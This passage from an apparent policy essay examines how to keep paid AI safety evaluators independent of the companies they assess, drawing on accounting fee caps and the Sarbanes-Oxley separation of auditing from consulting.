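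Skilled staff are the main cost, since public salaries rarely match those at AI companies. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reported a shortage of people able to evaluate AI and concerns that companies can capture the auditors they hire. It favoured more federal support for independent auditing, including help with access.

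A government that wants to beat a foreign rival, or that has praised its home companies, may also not welcome a report that would delay a release. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of American agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. This is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing under public supervision. An evaluator under a government contract would be more independent of OpenAI, but a president might be able to obtain a lenient result.

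### Caps on income from one client

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on fees from one client. For clients of public interest, such as listed companies, the threshold is 15% of the firm's total fees. If a client's fees exceed that share for two years in a row, an outside accountant must review the audit. After five years above the threshold, the firm must normally resign as auditor.

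A cap of this kind reduces the quasi-rent from a single relationship. In AI, an evaluator whose only income was equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds the 15% threshold. To comply, it would need a seventh client, donations or some other business. If Apollo's fee is about $720,000, as roughly estimated earlier, Apollo would need a total income of at least $4.8 million in the same year to stay within the cap.

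Accenture could easily stay under such a cap. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even a contract worth $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the total. A strict cap would therefore favour very large consulting firms over specialists, which seems perverse if the specialists are better at finding subversion. The firm-wide figure can also mislead. If most of Accenture's AI safety staff are assigned to Anthropic, their jobs may depend heavily on that contract even though it provides little of the firm's revenue.

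A cap for AI evaluators would also have to count compute credits, or a company could switch its support from cash to credits. Evaluators might sensibly start by publishing each company's share of their income, including credits, and accepting an outside review when that share exceeds a threshold. A ban could follow once more evaluators exist. These measures would cost almost nothing, but they would not address access or redaction.

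### Separating auditing from consulting

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The Act stops an audit firm from selling certain services to a company whose accounts it audits. These include bookkeeping, designing the company's financial information systems, running its internal audit and performing management functions. The firm may sell the same services to companies it doesn't audit. The client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must generally approve permitted services in advance.

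The Act also gave the audit committee, rather than managers, the job of appointing the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work. The lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. This gives the firm a reason to watch for staff seeking jobs with clients, since it could lose the client if one of them moves there.

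A firm might earn $700,000 for assessing OpenAI and $3 million a year from selling it monitoring software. A critical report could put all $3.7 million at risk, and the firm might also have to report that its own software had missed something. Under a version of Sarbanes-Oxley for AI, the firm would have to choose between the two roles at OpenAI. It could still sell the software to other companies, or assess OpenAI while another company supplied the monitoring.

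Goodfire would have a fairly easy choice. It would count as a consultant, because debugging a training run on its own platform resembles designing a client's information systems. It could keep the contract, but neither it nor OpenAI could present the work as an independent evaluation.

Apollo would be in a harder position. While it was assessing OpenAI, it could sell Watcher to other companies but not to OpenAI. Keeping the product staff on a separate team wouldn't help, because the American rules apply to the whole firm. Apollo probably also couldn't help OpenAI repair Codex's review feature, at least if the assessment covered that feature. OpenAI would lose some useful help, since the people who find a weakness are often best placed to fix it. Apollo could still describe the weakness in detail and leave the repair to OpenAI.

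Research on auditors gives mixed support for such a strict separation. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) linked consulting fees to signs that managers had manipulated profits. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. The threat of lawsuits may have kept those auditors careful. AI evaluators face little of that threat, so the case for separation may be stronger in AI than these studies suggest.

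OpenAI could copy one part of the Act without waiting for a law or losing an evaluator. It could let the Safety and Security Committee choose the evaluators, set their fees and approve any other business they do with the company. Because the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, OpenAI would need to staff the Committee with people who don't sit on both. Managers would no longer choose and pay the people who judge their work, although the money would still come from OpenAI.
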